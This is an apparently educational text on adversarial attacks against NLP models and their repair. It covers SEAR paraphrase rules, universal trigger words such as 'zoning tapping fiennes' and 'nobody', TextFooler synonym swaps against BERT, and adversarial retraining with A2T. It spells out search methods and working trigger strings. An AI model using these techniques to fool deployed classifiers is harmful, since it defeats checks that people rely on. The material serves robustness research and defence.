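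One rule on the list for the reading-comprehension model, "What VBZ → What's", overturned 2% of the correct answers. A version that covers all question pronouns but only the verb "is" overturned 70 answers, or 1%. A person then reads the list and rejects any rule that changes the meaning.

### The bugs

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on three models. The first answers questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a stretch of a Wikipedia passage. The second picks one of four answers to a question about an image. The third is fastText, a simple sentiment classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The percentages are shares of the answers that each model had originally got right. (The paper calls an overturned answer a "flip", which has nothing to do with HotFlip's character flips.)

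| Task | Rule | Example of a new error | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | ? → ?? | "How long is the Rhine??": from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| Reading comprehension | What VBZ → What's | "What's the NASUWT?": from "Trade unions" to "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
| Reading comprehension | What VBD (past-tense verb) → And what VBD | "And what did Tesla develop in 1887?": from "an induction motor" to "laboratory" | 2% |
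| Images | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which color is the jet?": from "gray" to "white" | 3.9% |
| Images | WP VBZ → WP's | "Who's holding the baby": from "woman" to "man" | 3.3% |
| Images | color → colour | "What colour is the tray?": from "pink" to "green" | 2.2% |
| Images | ADV (adverb) is → ADV's | "Where's the jet?": from "sky" to "airport" | 2.1% |
| Sentiment | is → was | "It was a really good show to watch": from positive to negative | 4% |
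| Sentiment | movie → film | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked": from negative to positive | 2% |
| Sentiment | film → movie | "Excellent movie": from positive to negative | 1% |

The wrong answer about the Rhine is the population of Cologne, which appears in the same passage. The training data probably explains some of the other errors. None of the image model's training questions began with "Which", and "colour" was probably rare because the data had an American bias. Together, the four image rules turned more than 10% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

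In a Stanford reading group write-up, *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, Allen Nie (2019) points out that these percentages don't show how many texts a rule applies to. If only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", changing it to "colour" fools the model every time the rule is applied. The extra question mark can be added to any question, and about 97% of the correct answers stayed correct when it was. The percentages also leave out wrong answers that an edit happens to correct, so accuracy may fall by less than these figures.

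### People against the algorithm

The first user study compared how well people and the algorithm found individual adversaries. Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 inputs that the model had handled correctly from each of the image and sentiment tasks, and showed every input to three crowd workers. Each worker could reword the text up to ten times, seeing immediately whether the model's answer changed, and then chose the successful attempt closest to the original. The second condition used the algorithm's highest-scoring adversary, and in the third, workers chose from its top five. At least ten other workers then rated each adversary's similarity to the original from 1 to 5, and it counted only if the median rating was 4 or more.

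| Who found the adversary | Images | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7% | 25.3% |
| Algorithm | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| People choosing from the algorithm's top five | 45.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm did about as well as people. Combining the two worked clearly better because the algorithm's top-scoring paraphrase was not always equivalent in meaning, but a good one was often among its first five. Redwood Research later gave its human attackers tools that suggested edits. HotFlip's word swaps had worked on only about 2% of sentences, though against a different classifier.

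People and the algorithm also found different kinds of adversarial examples. In about a third of the comparisons, only one of them succeeded. The algorithm's examples differed from the original text by an average of 6.2 characters for questions about images and 9.0 for sentiment analysis, while people's differed by 18.1 and 43.3. For example, the algorithm changed "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?", while one person changed "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", which requires looking at the picture. The algorithm uses back-translation, which can't take the picture into account and mostly keeps the structure of the sentence.

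In the second study, 26 students, graduates and professors had about 15 minutes per task to write up to ten meaning-preserving rules that would cause as many errors as possible. All of them had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The software showed them how many errors each rule caused and which texts it changed. Afterwards they reviewed 20 of the algorithm's rules, and only the first ten they accepted counted.

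| | Images | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by the experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers overturned by the algorithm's rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers overturned by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing the algorithm's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The experts had to think of rewordings that were always safe and also guess where the model was weak. Part-of-speech tags would have made their rules broader, but only half of the experts tried them on the image task and 36% on the sentiment task. The time comparison slightly favors the algorithm because it leaves out computing time and the experts already knew the task when they started reviewing, but the gap in errors is too wide for that to matter much.

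The rules needed expert review even after passing the 90% filter. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 of the 20 sentiment rules but only 8.7 of the 20 image rules. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". The filter uses the same score as the search for paraphrases, so it repeats that score's mistakes. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the score penalises changed prepositions too little and favours common words. It is also inaccurate for long texts, which restricts the method to sentences.

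### Retraining on the rules

To repair the models, Ribeiro and colleagues kept only the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted. That left the four image rules in the table above, including the contraction rule, and 16 sentiment rules. They applied the rules to the training texts, added the altered texts to the original training data and retrained both models.

The retest applied the same rules to validation texts that the model had handled correctly. A fully repaired model would make no errors on this set.

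| Model | Error on the rule-edited texts | Error on unedited texts |
|---|---|---|
| Images, original | 12.6% | 44.4% |
| Images, retrained | 1.4% | 45.7% |
| Sentiment, original | 12.6% | 22.1% |
| Sentiment, retrained | 3.4% | 21.3% |

Retraining removed about 89% of the image model's errors on edited texts and 73% of the sentiment model's. The changes on unedited texts were no larger than Ribeiro and colleagues would expect from retraining with a different random seed.

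This result is much better than HotFlip's, whose attack still succeeded on 69% of items after retraining, but the HotFlip retest searched for new attacks on the retrained model. This test applied the same rules to new texts. The image model had seen "colour" in training, so its low error on that word shows that it learned the spelling, but it might still fail on "What shade is the tray?". Ribeiro and colleagues report no new search for paraphrases that fool the retrained models. They also chose the rules by how many errors each caused on the validation data, so the 12.6% may be somewhat higher than the rate on fresh texts.

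In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) ran a test of this kind with two rules of their own. Their model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One rule swapped subject and object, which mostly produces a contradiction. The other attached the same adjective to a different noun, which mostly produces a pair where neither relation holds.

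| Training | Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects | Accuracy on moved adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| With swapped subjects and objects | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| With moved adjectives | 1.0% | 99.6% |

Each repair made the model almost perfect on its own rule but barely helped on the other. Training on swaps also made the model label 26.9% of the adjective pairs contradictions, up from 9.6%, so it had partly learned to predict "contradiction" whenever two sentences contained the same words. These rules change the correct answer, whereas those of Ribeiro and colleagues preserve it, so the image and sentiment models may behave differently.

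Tests that Ribeiro and colleagues later helped develop allow a closer comparison. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) presented *CheckList*, which lists linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, and helps people write tests for each. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained BERT models on these tests together with ordinary data, leaving out one type of test at a time. They combined the share of tests passed and the score on ordinary test data into a single number from 0 to 100.

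| Task | No training on tests | Test types used in training | Test types left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 |
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 |

On unfamiliar test types, the gain in reading comprehension vanished, while most of the gain in sentiment analysis remained. A retest on familiar types alone would have made both repairs look excellent. The sentiment score fell to 80.1 when Luz de Araujo and Roth left a whole capability out of training instead of a single type of test. When they tried a second round of training on the tests alone, the reading model passed most of the familiar tests, but its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the original training data in the mix, which probably helps explain why their models stayed accurate.

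### Rewording and newer models

Large language models still make errors when someone rewords a question. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them on 1,000 SQuAD questions, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score by 3.38 points, and changing the grammar lowered it by 2.72. Grammatical rules again determined which edits were possible. For example, a sentence could become passive only if it had a direct object and its main verb wasn't "have". The researchers didn't search for edits that would fool a particular model, so these results are averages, not worst cases.

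Keeping the meaning is still difficult. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the same models' scores by 7.72 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. But in one example from Kostić and colleagues, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who knew the theory hesitate.

How much rewording matters depends on the model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy dropped on six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most harmful edit of each kind. Paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.38 points on average, while word-level edits such as typos and extra spaces lowered it by 6.49. For OpenAI's GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, the drops were 5.66 and 9.32 points.

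The remaining failures may also be harder to express as rules. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied six published types of rewrite to MMLU questions that two models had answered correctly. Qwen3-32B got 8% of the rewritten questions wrong (193 of 2,394), and Gemma 4 31B got 7% wrong (185 of 2,568). A later experiment tested Qwen on logic questions with the answer options listed in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order, and none did in all four. A search-and-replace rule is useful when the same edit causes errors on many texts, but most of these rewrites didn't consistently cause an error even on a single question.

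Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern while testing a current form of the repair, which mixes several phrasings of each prompt into the training data. On average, 54% of the variation in a model's results on an example came from the combination of phrasing and example, so few phrasings were consistently good or bad across examples. The extra phrasings raised accuracy but did not reliably make the models more consistent across phrasings. This may be partly because the phrasings interfere with one another in training. For 57% of the trained weights, at least two phrasings had gradients pointing in opposite directions. Sadrieh resolved these conflicts before each update instead of averaging the gradients. When all of a model's weights were trained, this nearly halved the variation, with little loss of accuracy.

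## Trigger words that mislead a model on almost any input

A rule such as "replace *color* with *colour*" can only expose a bug in texts that contain *color*. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for universal triggers, short word sequences that cause the same error on almost any text. When they put one of these, "zoning tapping fiennes", in front of positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them fell from 86.2% to 29.1%.

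An attacker has to search for a trigger only once, and then anyone can paste it into a text, even without access to the model. Triggers are also useful to developers, because a word that misleads the model on thousands of unrelated texts must exploit something general that the model has learned, while a single HotFlip edit may work because of one text's particular wording.

### One trigger for a whole dataset

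Wallace and colleagues state the goal of the search as follows:

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv};t))\right]$$

Here t is a text from the dataset T, and the model f receives it with the trigger t_adv in front. The loss L is computed for ỹ, the wrong label the attacker wants. This search lowers the average loss for ỹ over many texts, whereas HotFlip raises the loss for one text's correct label.

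The search starts from a neutral sequence such as "the the the" and replaces one word at a time. It ranks the possible replacements with HotFlip's gradient estimate, here written with embeddings:

$$\arg\min_{e'_i\in\mathcal{V}}\; \left(e'_i - e_{adv_i}\right)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_{adv_i}}\mathcal{L}$$

The first factor is the embedding of a candidate word from the vocabulary V minus the embedding of the current trigger word. The second is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of texts. Their product estimates how much swapping in the candidate would change the average loss, so the method picks the candidate with the most negative product.

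Averaging changes which word that is. This table shows invented estimates for three positive reviews when the attacker wants the answer "negative".

| Candidate | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequel | −2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| matinee | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| zoning | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | **−0.9** |

An attack on review 1 alone would choose "sequel", and one on review 2 alone would choose "matinee", but each of these words makes the other two reviews harder to flip. "Zoning" has a moderate effect on all three, so it has the best average. Because the current trigger word is the same in every text, the program can average the gradients first and then score each candidate once for the whole batch.

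As with HotFlip, the estimate works best for shortlisting candidates. Wallace and colleagues ran the sentiment model on the 20 highest-ranked candidates for each position and kept the one with the lowest actual loss, which greatly improved the results. Using a wider beam made little or no difference for classifiers.

A batch also evens out the irregularities of a single text's gradient. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues tried using a single text instead. They made ten altered copies of its embeddings, using one of two methods, and averaged the copies' gradients. On film reviews, the batch search also found 16 of their 21 trigger words, so one text was often enough to locate the model's weak points. But against one convolutional network for Yelp reviews, neither method found a trigger that worked on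 any text, while the batch search found one that always worked.

### Film reviews

The sentiment classifier was an LSTM trained on sentences from film reviews. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the triggers, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review could change the correct label. The trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" pushed predictions from negative to positive, the reverse of "zoning tapping fiennes", and cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. On positive reviews, the best single word reduced accuracy to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

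Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, compared universal triggers with attacks that tailor their edits to each text. On two sets of film reviews, a universal trigger of two words per sentence cut a convolutional classifier's accuracy to at most 2.8%, while TextFooler's synonym swaps left it between 26% and 70%. Unlike a trigger, though, TextFooler has to preserve the text's meaning. When Le and colleagues discarded the triggered texts that failed TextFooler's similarity check, accuracy under the trigger attack was 28% to 30%, still mostly lower than under TextFooler.

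### "Nobody" and the inference models

The most informative results come from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise, a model labels the hypothesis as entailment (it must be true), neutral (it might be true) or contradiction (it can't be true). Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for that word using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and DA. They kept a third model out of the search: DA-ELMo, which has the same design as DA but uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding words. The figures are percentages of test pairs that each model got right.

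| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | None | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

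Putting "nobody" in front made DA label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The attack worked about as well on DA-ELMo as on the two models it was built for, which is less surprising given that all three models were trained on the same data.

In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) used trigger words found on ESIM to attack ELECTRA-small, a pre-trained relative of BERT. The triggers lowered its accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.23% to 25.78%, while randomly chosen words lowered it to 71.20%.

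One objection is that adding a trigger such as "nobody" may change the right answer. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, ran the trigger search on a fact-checking model that compares claims with evidence. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words, and putting "none" in front of a true claim arguably makes it false. They then added a second term to the search that favoured words that kept the claim's meaning, and only one of the 18 best triggers was a negation word. The new triggers were much weaker. The model's F1 score on supported claims (where 1 is perfect) was 0.938 without triggers, 0.060 with the original triggers and 0.702 with the new ones.

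Because "nobody" is a negation, some of the errors it caused on SNLI may not be real errors. But "championship", which has no negative meaning, caused just as many errors on entailment pairs, mostly because the models switched their predictions to "neutral".

### Tracing the triggers to the training data

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had already found patterns in SNLI that could explain these results. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses from photo captions. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To contradict a caption, many workers negated it, said that the people in it were sleeping, or replaced dogs with cats. To write a true sentence, many used a more general word, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach.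 According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every SNLI hypothesis that contains "nobody is" has the label "contradiction".

A model can exploit these habits without comparing the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. ESIM, a model that uses both sentences, scored 92.6% on the test pairs the simple classifier got right and 71.3% on the rest. Similar clues exist in newer data. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a result on TruthfulQA-v2, a multiple-choice test for language models, in which a small model trained on the answer options alone reached 83%.

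To check whether the triggers came from these habits, Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log\frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

They first added 100 to every count, so that rare words wouldn't dominate. Suppose there are three equally common labels and a word occurs 300 times, always in contradictions. The adjusted counts are 400, 100 and 100, so contradictions make up two thirds of the total, twice the expected third, and the word's PMI is log 2, or 0.69. If the word occurs only three times, all in contradictions, the adjusted counts are 103, 100 and 100, and the PMI is close to zero.

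They ranked the whole vocabulary this way for each label, then looked up the ranks of ten triggers that push the model towards that label. All ten triggers for "contradiction" were in the top 5% of words associated with that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten triggers for "neutral" were in the top 5% for their label, but only five of the ten for "entailment" were.

A high rank doesn't prove that the association causes the errors, so they also chose words for their high PMI with contradiction, without any gradient search, and put them in front of entailment pairs. "No" cut DA's accuracy to 2.26%, and "tv" cut it to 1.45%. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) measured how much each word contributed to an SNLI model's answers and found that "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction that contained it.

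The models have learned the shortcut of answering "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a word typical of contradictions. The failure region is the set of pairs for which that answer is wrong, and it probably includes ordinary sentences. If the premise describes an empty street, "Nobody is on the street" is true, but these models would probably call it a contradiction.

### Why contradictions were harder to attack

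Single words lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by only about 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect the drop was small because the models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise, and a trigger that is the same for every pair can't increase that overlap.

This would explain why contradictions rarely turned into entailments, but not why so few turned into "neutral", a label with strong trigger words of its own. Verma and Agarwal suggest another reason. Contradictions often already contain a giveaway word such as "sleeping", which a single added word has to outweigh. In their count, the five words most closely tied to contradiction occurred 312 times, compared with 128 times for the top five for neutral and 57 for entailment.

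Longer triggers are more effective. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used an eight-word trigger against ESIM and reduced the model's accuracy on contradictions from 79.83% to 23.02%.

### What triggers showed about question answering

Wallace and colleagues also attacked BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, on SQuAD. They chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for questions that ask where something is. They then used the search to find words to put around it and added the whole sequence to the start of every passage. BiDAF gave exactly this false answer to 46.7% of the "where" questions. Adding "new york" alone worked on 16.9%, so the surrounding words mattered. The choice of false answer mattered much less, since replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and keeping the rest gave a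 success rate of 49.2%.

They then cut each question down to its question word, "where?", and the trigger now worked every time. BiDAF apparently selected text that resembled a place in a typical setting, and the rest of the question often had too little influence to change the answer.

Word counts explain less here than they did for SNLI. Wallace and colleagues built triggers from the words that most often surround the answers to "where" questions, but the best of 20 attempts succeeded on only 19.9% of those questions.

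The SQuAD triggers were also more specific to one model. The "where" trigger worked on 5.9% of questions against a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings. A trigger found using two BiDAF models together worked on 30.7%. Removing some of its words and punctuation raised this to 51.3%, because part of the trigger had suited only the models used in the search.

### Triggers that read like English

A reader or a simple filter would easily notice a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues therefore used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They adjusted the numbers instead of the words, and stayed close to the starting numbers to keep the phrases fluent. They also barred sentiment words. The trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%, while an unrestricted eight-word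 trigger cut it to 15.51%. Human raters judged 44% of the texts from Song and colleagues' attack natural, compared with 23% for the unrestricted attack and 83% for unedited text.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept the word-by-word search and added two filters. The words had to follow a common part-of-speech pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and the language model GPT-2 had to assign the phrase a reasonably high probability. Their triggers cut accuracy to as little as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones, from about 90% in both cases.

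However, the triggers could include sentiment words, and two of them are "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". A rave review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" is at best mixed, so these edits probably don't preserve the correct label. Even adding "bad bad bad" cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%.

### Retraining on triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues repaired their classifier by alternating attack and training. In each round, they searched for new triggers to make the current model classify negative reviews as positive. They then added triggers to the start of randomly chosen training reviews, left the labels unchanged, and trained for up to five epochs. They ran 100 rounds, which took about two hours, with three mixes of training data.

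| Training data | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.47% | 3.04% |
| Original reviews plus 60% with triggers | 78.74% | 32.94% |
| Original reviews plus 100% with triggers | 78.03% | 32.94% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.88% | 48.83% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12% as the starting point instead of 3.04%. That figure matches the earlier experiment with grammatical triggers.)

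Leaving out the original reviews gave the best result in both columns, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the triggers made the training data more varied. But each mix was run only once, and accuracy under attack fluctuated a lot from round to round. In a shorter test of 20 rounds, the 60% mix did better than the 100% mix (23.13% versus 17.05%).

A more serious problem is that both columns cover only negative reviews, because the paper tests each attack on reviews with the label it is meant to change. A model that called every review negative would score 100% in both. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model becoming more likely to predict "negative" for any review, and the paper gives no figures for positive reviews after retraining.

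The repaired model still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong. It failed, for example, on "the lower your expectations, the more you'll enjoy it" but withstood the attack on a review saying that a great cast couldn't lift the film "out of the familiar". Arockiaraj and colleagues found no pattern in the remaining errors. They ran the repair on one dataset and one sentiment classifier, whose architecture they don't name, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for BERT or another task.

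### Does the shortcut go away?

Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the weakness came from the data, not the model. They follow the reasoning of Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), who train a model on a few difficult examples in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. If the model soon handles them correctly and does no worse on other examples, its original training data probably lacked such examples. Otherwise, the model itself may be unable to learn them.

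Verma and Agarwal gave ELECTRA-small a dose of this kind: 6,000 SNLI pairs, half of them with trigger words in front of the hypothesis.

| Correct label | Triggers, before repair | Triggers, after repair | No triggers, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 25.78% | 90.13% | 88.92% |
| Neutral | 25.76% | 87.53% | 84.81% |
| Contradiction | 83.63% | 91.96% | 91.16% |

The repair looks complete, but the retest used the same kind of trigger words and did not search for new ones. The repaired model also did slightly better with triggers than without them, for all three labels. This may be chance, but each trigger was designed for one label, with "nobody" aimed at entailment pairs and "cats" at neutral ones. If the training data kept these pairings, the model could have learned a new shortcut, that "nobody" at the start means entailment. Verma and Agarwal describe the triggers as uniformly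 distributed in the training data. If that means each trigger appeared equally often with every label, it rules this explanation out. Testing the model with "nobody" in front of neutral pairs would have settled the question.

An earlier experiment shows how narrow such a repair can be. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages and retrained BiDAF on them. Its score on the attacked passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4 out of 100. When they moved the sentence to the beginning and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly above the original model's 34.3. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that more varied adversarial examples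 made a model considerably more robust. The two trigger repairs always put the trigger at the front, and neither paper reports testing triggers elsewhere, such as the suffixes used in later attacks on larger classifiers.

A dataset can also contain more shortcuts than a search finds. When Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from different points, they kept finding triggers that worked about equally well. Le and colleagues attacked their own models several times and trained a detector on the triggers they found. They tested it against an attacker who skipped the 20 best candidates at each step. The detector caught only 35.9% of the attacks on a recurrent network trained on film reviews. Le and colleagues attribute its weakness on this dataset to the large number of giveaway words, some of which their own searches had missed.

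Their alternative is to plant weak points in the model on purpose, so that a trigger search finds one of them and a detector can recognise it. With five planted words per label, the detector caught 89.4% of the same attacks. It did much worse when the attacker could also inspect the detector. The defence also leaves the original shortcuts in the model.

Changing the data is difficult because removing one clue can create another. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in entailment and neutral pairs, where it would become a clue to those labels. They recommend balancing such words across the labels instead. Retraining on triggers does a little of this balancing, but only for the words the search has found.

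*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a repair that doesn't need a list of words. The repair first trains a model on the hypotheses alone, then gives less weight to the pairs that are easy for this model. The paper also measures the shortcut directly, by how often the repaired model agrees with the hypothesis-only model. Agreement fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, so the repair weakened the shortcut only slightly. No such measurement is reported for either of the trigger repairs.

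## Synonym swaps against BERT: retraining, invalid examples and guarantees

A trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes" stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. A synonym attack replaces existing words, so the edited text can still read like an ordinary review or news item. Under HotFlip's strict conditions, such swaps fooled a word-level classifier on only 2% of sentences. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used looser conditions. Its black-box attack, TextFooler, cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words.

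Retraining on these examples is harder than finding them. TextFooler is too slow to run throughout training, and some of its swaps change the meaning of the text, which leaves the example with the wrong label.

### How TextFooler chooses its swaps

TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. If the deletion changes the predicted class, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's score. The toy model from the first section gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without "perfect" the probability is 0.55, so that word's importance is 0.35.

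The attack ignores stop words and takes the others in order of importance. For each word, it goes through four steps:

1. It collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of embeddings that its makers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those that change the sentence too much. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, measures the change.
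4. It runs the classifier on the candidates that are left. If any of them changes the answer, the attack keeps the one that best preserves the sentence and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In one example, an LSTM correctly labelled a review negative when it complained about film characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the LSTM labelled the altered review positive.

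The table shows the results against BERT in 2020. MR is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
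| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Much of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the MR sentences correctly.

They also tried to repair BERT by retraining it. They took the altered examples from the MR and SNLI training sets that had fooled BERT, added them to the training data with their original labels, trained a new BERT model and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) had described an earlier synonym attack and reported that training on its output added no robustness.

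### A2T: a search cheap enough for training

Both of those repairs used a fixed batch of examples. A model can learn that batch and remain weak elsewhere, so it makes sense to keep attacking the model as it changes. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces a faster attack for this purpose, A2T ("Attacking to Training").

A2T keeps TextFooler's general plan but ranks the words by gradient instead of by deletion. The importance of word i is

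$$I(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \right\rVert_1$$

A2T measures a word's importance by summing the absolute values in the gradient of the loss L with respect to the word's embedding e_i. If BERT splits a word into several tokens, A2T averages over them. One forward and one backward pass give the importance of every word, whereas measuring importance by deleting each word in turn takes a forward pass per word, or more than 200 for a typical IMDB review.

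A2T uses the gradient only to choose which words to replace, and takes the replacements from a list of synonyms. HotFlip also uses the gradient to predict which replacement will increase the model's loss most, but that estimate is often poor for whole words.

The two rankings can differ, though. In the toy model, the score is the sum of what the words contribute, so every word has the same gradient, (−0.20, 0.10), and the same importance, 0.30. This gives A2T no basis for starting with "perfect". In a real network the words interact and their gradients differ, and Yoo and Qi cite earlier tests in which gradient ranking was the fastest method and came close to deletion in success rate.

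A2T also saves time on the other steps. It finds the nearest neighbours of every word once and stores them. To check that a sentence keeps its meaning, it uses a version of DistilBERT that needs a tenth of the graphics memory of TextFooler's encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took TextFooler 17,268 seconds. Switching to gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988 seconds, about a third of TextFooler's time.

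Training starts with one ordinary epoch, followed by three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, the program shuffles the training texts and attacks them one after another until it has enough successful examples to equal 20% of the training set. It skips texts on which the attack fails. The model then trains on the original texts and the new examples together:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y)\right]$$

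Here A is the attack, which turns a text x into an adversarial example, and α is the weight given to these examples. Yoo and Qi set α to 1, so both losses count equally. In the formula that Mądry and colleagues proposed, the model trains on the text with the highest loss that the allowed edits can produce. A2T's attack instead stops at the first text that changes the model's answer, even if other swaps would raise the loss further.

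Yoo and Qi also compromise on the schedule, refreshing the adversarial examples only once per epoch. HotFlip made new ones at every training step, but an attack that needs a second network to check meaning won't fit on the same graphics card as a BERT model in training. For their 20,000 IMDB training reviews, a 20% share is 4,000 examples. At the speeds they measured, 4,000 attacks would take 6.7 hours with A2T and 19 hours with TextFooler, and the real times would be longer because failed attacks also take time. When they varied the share from zero to 100%, 20% gave the most robust model.

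### Before and after retraining

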